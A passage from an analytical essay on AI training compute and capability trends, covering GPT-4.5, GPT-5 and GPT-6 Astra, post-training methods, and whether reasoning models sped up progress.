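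Ordinary spending has grown so much that a trillion dollars now buys a shorter lead than it would have in 2020. Such a large project would also be harder to hide. Spending $200 billion a year would equal about a fifth of the world's investment in AI infrastructure, and outside researchers already use satellite images to estimate the size of training clusters. Still, a lead of one to three years could matter a great deal to rivals, even though AI Impacts would not record it as a discontinuity.

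The post that began the 2020 discussion tried to estimate how common discontinuities are. Its author examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had shown a big discontinuity. About a third of those might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which suggests a rate of roughly 10%. The author raised this to 30% for AI, partly because GPT-3 was "maybe a discontinuity for language models". But if GPT-3 came from an opportunity to spend that companies have since used up, it is a poor reason to expect another jump of the same kind.

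### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI's later models show that a larger training run doesn't guarantee another jump like GPT-3's. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had much more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than earlier models, but many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

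How much more training compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4 is uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, but that estimate appears to come from benchmark scores. It can't be used to judge whether GPT-4.5 underperformed, because this method would underestimate the compute of a large model that performed poorly. The estimated number of chips and days of training implies between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute.

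GPT-4.5's muted reception is compatible with an unchanged scaling law. Under DeepMind's law, training with ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by about 0.04 if model size and the amount of text were optimally balanced. The same law gives a fall of 0.28 from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The 0.04 estimate applies the law far beyond the models used to derive it, and a small fall in loss can still bring useful abilities. But nobody should have expected GPT-4.5 to bring as large an improvement as GPT-3 had. People also compared it with models newer than GPT-4, which had benefited from two years of better techniques. It looked much more impressive next to the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

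GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have been hard to achieve. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. H100s are about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would have needed about 800,000 H100s for the same time. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and for serving users. He considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because it would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year.

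OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new methods of post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods, a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

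OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and competitors were putting it under pressure to release something soon. Its spending on compute for research and training was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Comparing only final training runs can therefore mislead, because a company's inputs can grow while its flagship model's training run shrinks.

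Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas.

OpenAI hasn't published how many operations Astra's training took. It used Nvidia Blackwell chips, which can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would complete about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. If that is roughly right, Astra took around 2,500 times as much compute as GPT-3 and more than Grok 4. But fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would reach 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, and fivefold growth would reach 7.5 × 10²⁷. Astra would have needed about seven months at this speed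 to reach the lower figure. The most recent part of the compute trend is the least certain, because it depends on runs whose size developers no longer disclose. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, another 400,000 chips are due to come online for whatever OpenAI trains next.

Astra also shows how hard it has become to separate the causes of an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and other models helped supervise the training. Astra scored 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. On a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the score rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. OpenAI has not published a series of smaller models with the same technique, as it did for GPT-3, so outsiders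 can't tell how much of either result came from scale.

### Did reasoning models change the returns?

The new post-training methods produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

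Progress has been faster since then. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, and o3 scored 147.1 seven months later.

Larger final training runs can't account for this. If fivefold growth in training compute had produced all of the earlier 6 points a year, and each further fivefold increase were worth another 6, gaining 14 points a year would require compute to grow 43-fold every year. If better algorithms had supplied some of the 6 points, compute would have had to grow even faster. But the training compute of the best-performing models grew more slowly than that of the largest ones. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less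 than three times its training compute.

Returns rose relative to the compute of the final run, so a developer with the same budget could train a better model than before. Unlike with GPT-3, spending the same money earlier would probably not have worked. A company that spent ten times as much on post-training in 2022, with the methods of the time, would probably not have gotten a reasoning model.

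Still, some of the gain came from inputs that the usual count leaves out. Reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer, and writing ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much compute. Developers also spent more on experiments to find methods that worked. If x in the earlier formula included all of this, it would have grown faster than it does when only final training runs are counted, and the improvement in returns would look smaller.

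The saving from reasoning training is also hard to measure exactly. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses it as the extra training compute that a model without reasoning would need for the same performance. The comparison works best with two models that differ only in reasoning training, but it isn't clear that any public pair does. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, may have other improvements over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few models are suitable, and some of those may have been trained on test questions.

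Another doubt is that reasoning training may have continued an acceleration that began with something else. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Progress on a separate measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits a curve that puts the start of faster progress in February or March 2024, and it finds several models without built-in reasoning already on the faster trend. Such estimated dates are imprecise, however.

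The speedup may also be narrower than the index suggests. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many benchmarks test those subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with results that are harder to check.

After the change in technique, spending on post-training also had a period of catch-up growth. It started at about 1% of pretraining compute, so developers could multiply it quickly without adding much to the total bill. One estimate is that they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pretraining after eight months, and another tenfold increase would make it by far the largest part of the budget. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than a year. After that, post-training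 could grow only about as fast as developers' total compute, the same limit that language models faced after they reached the frontier in 2020.
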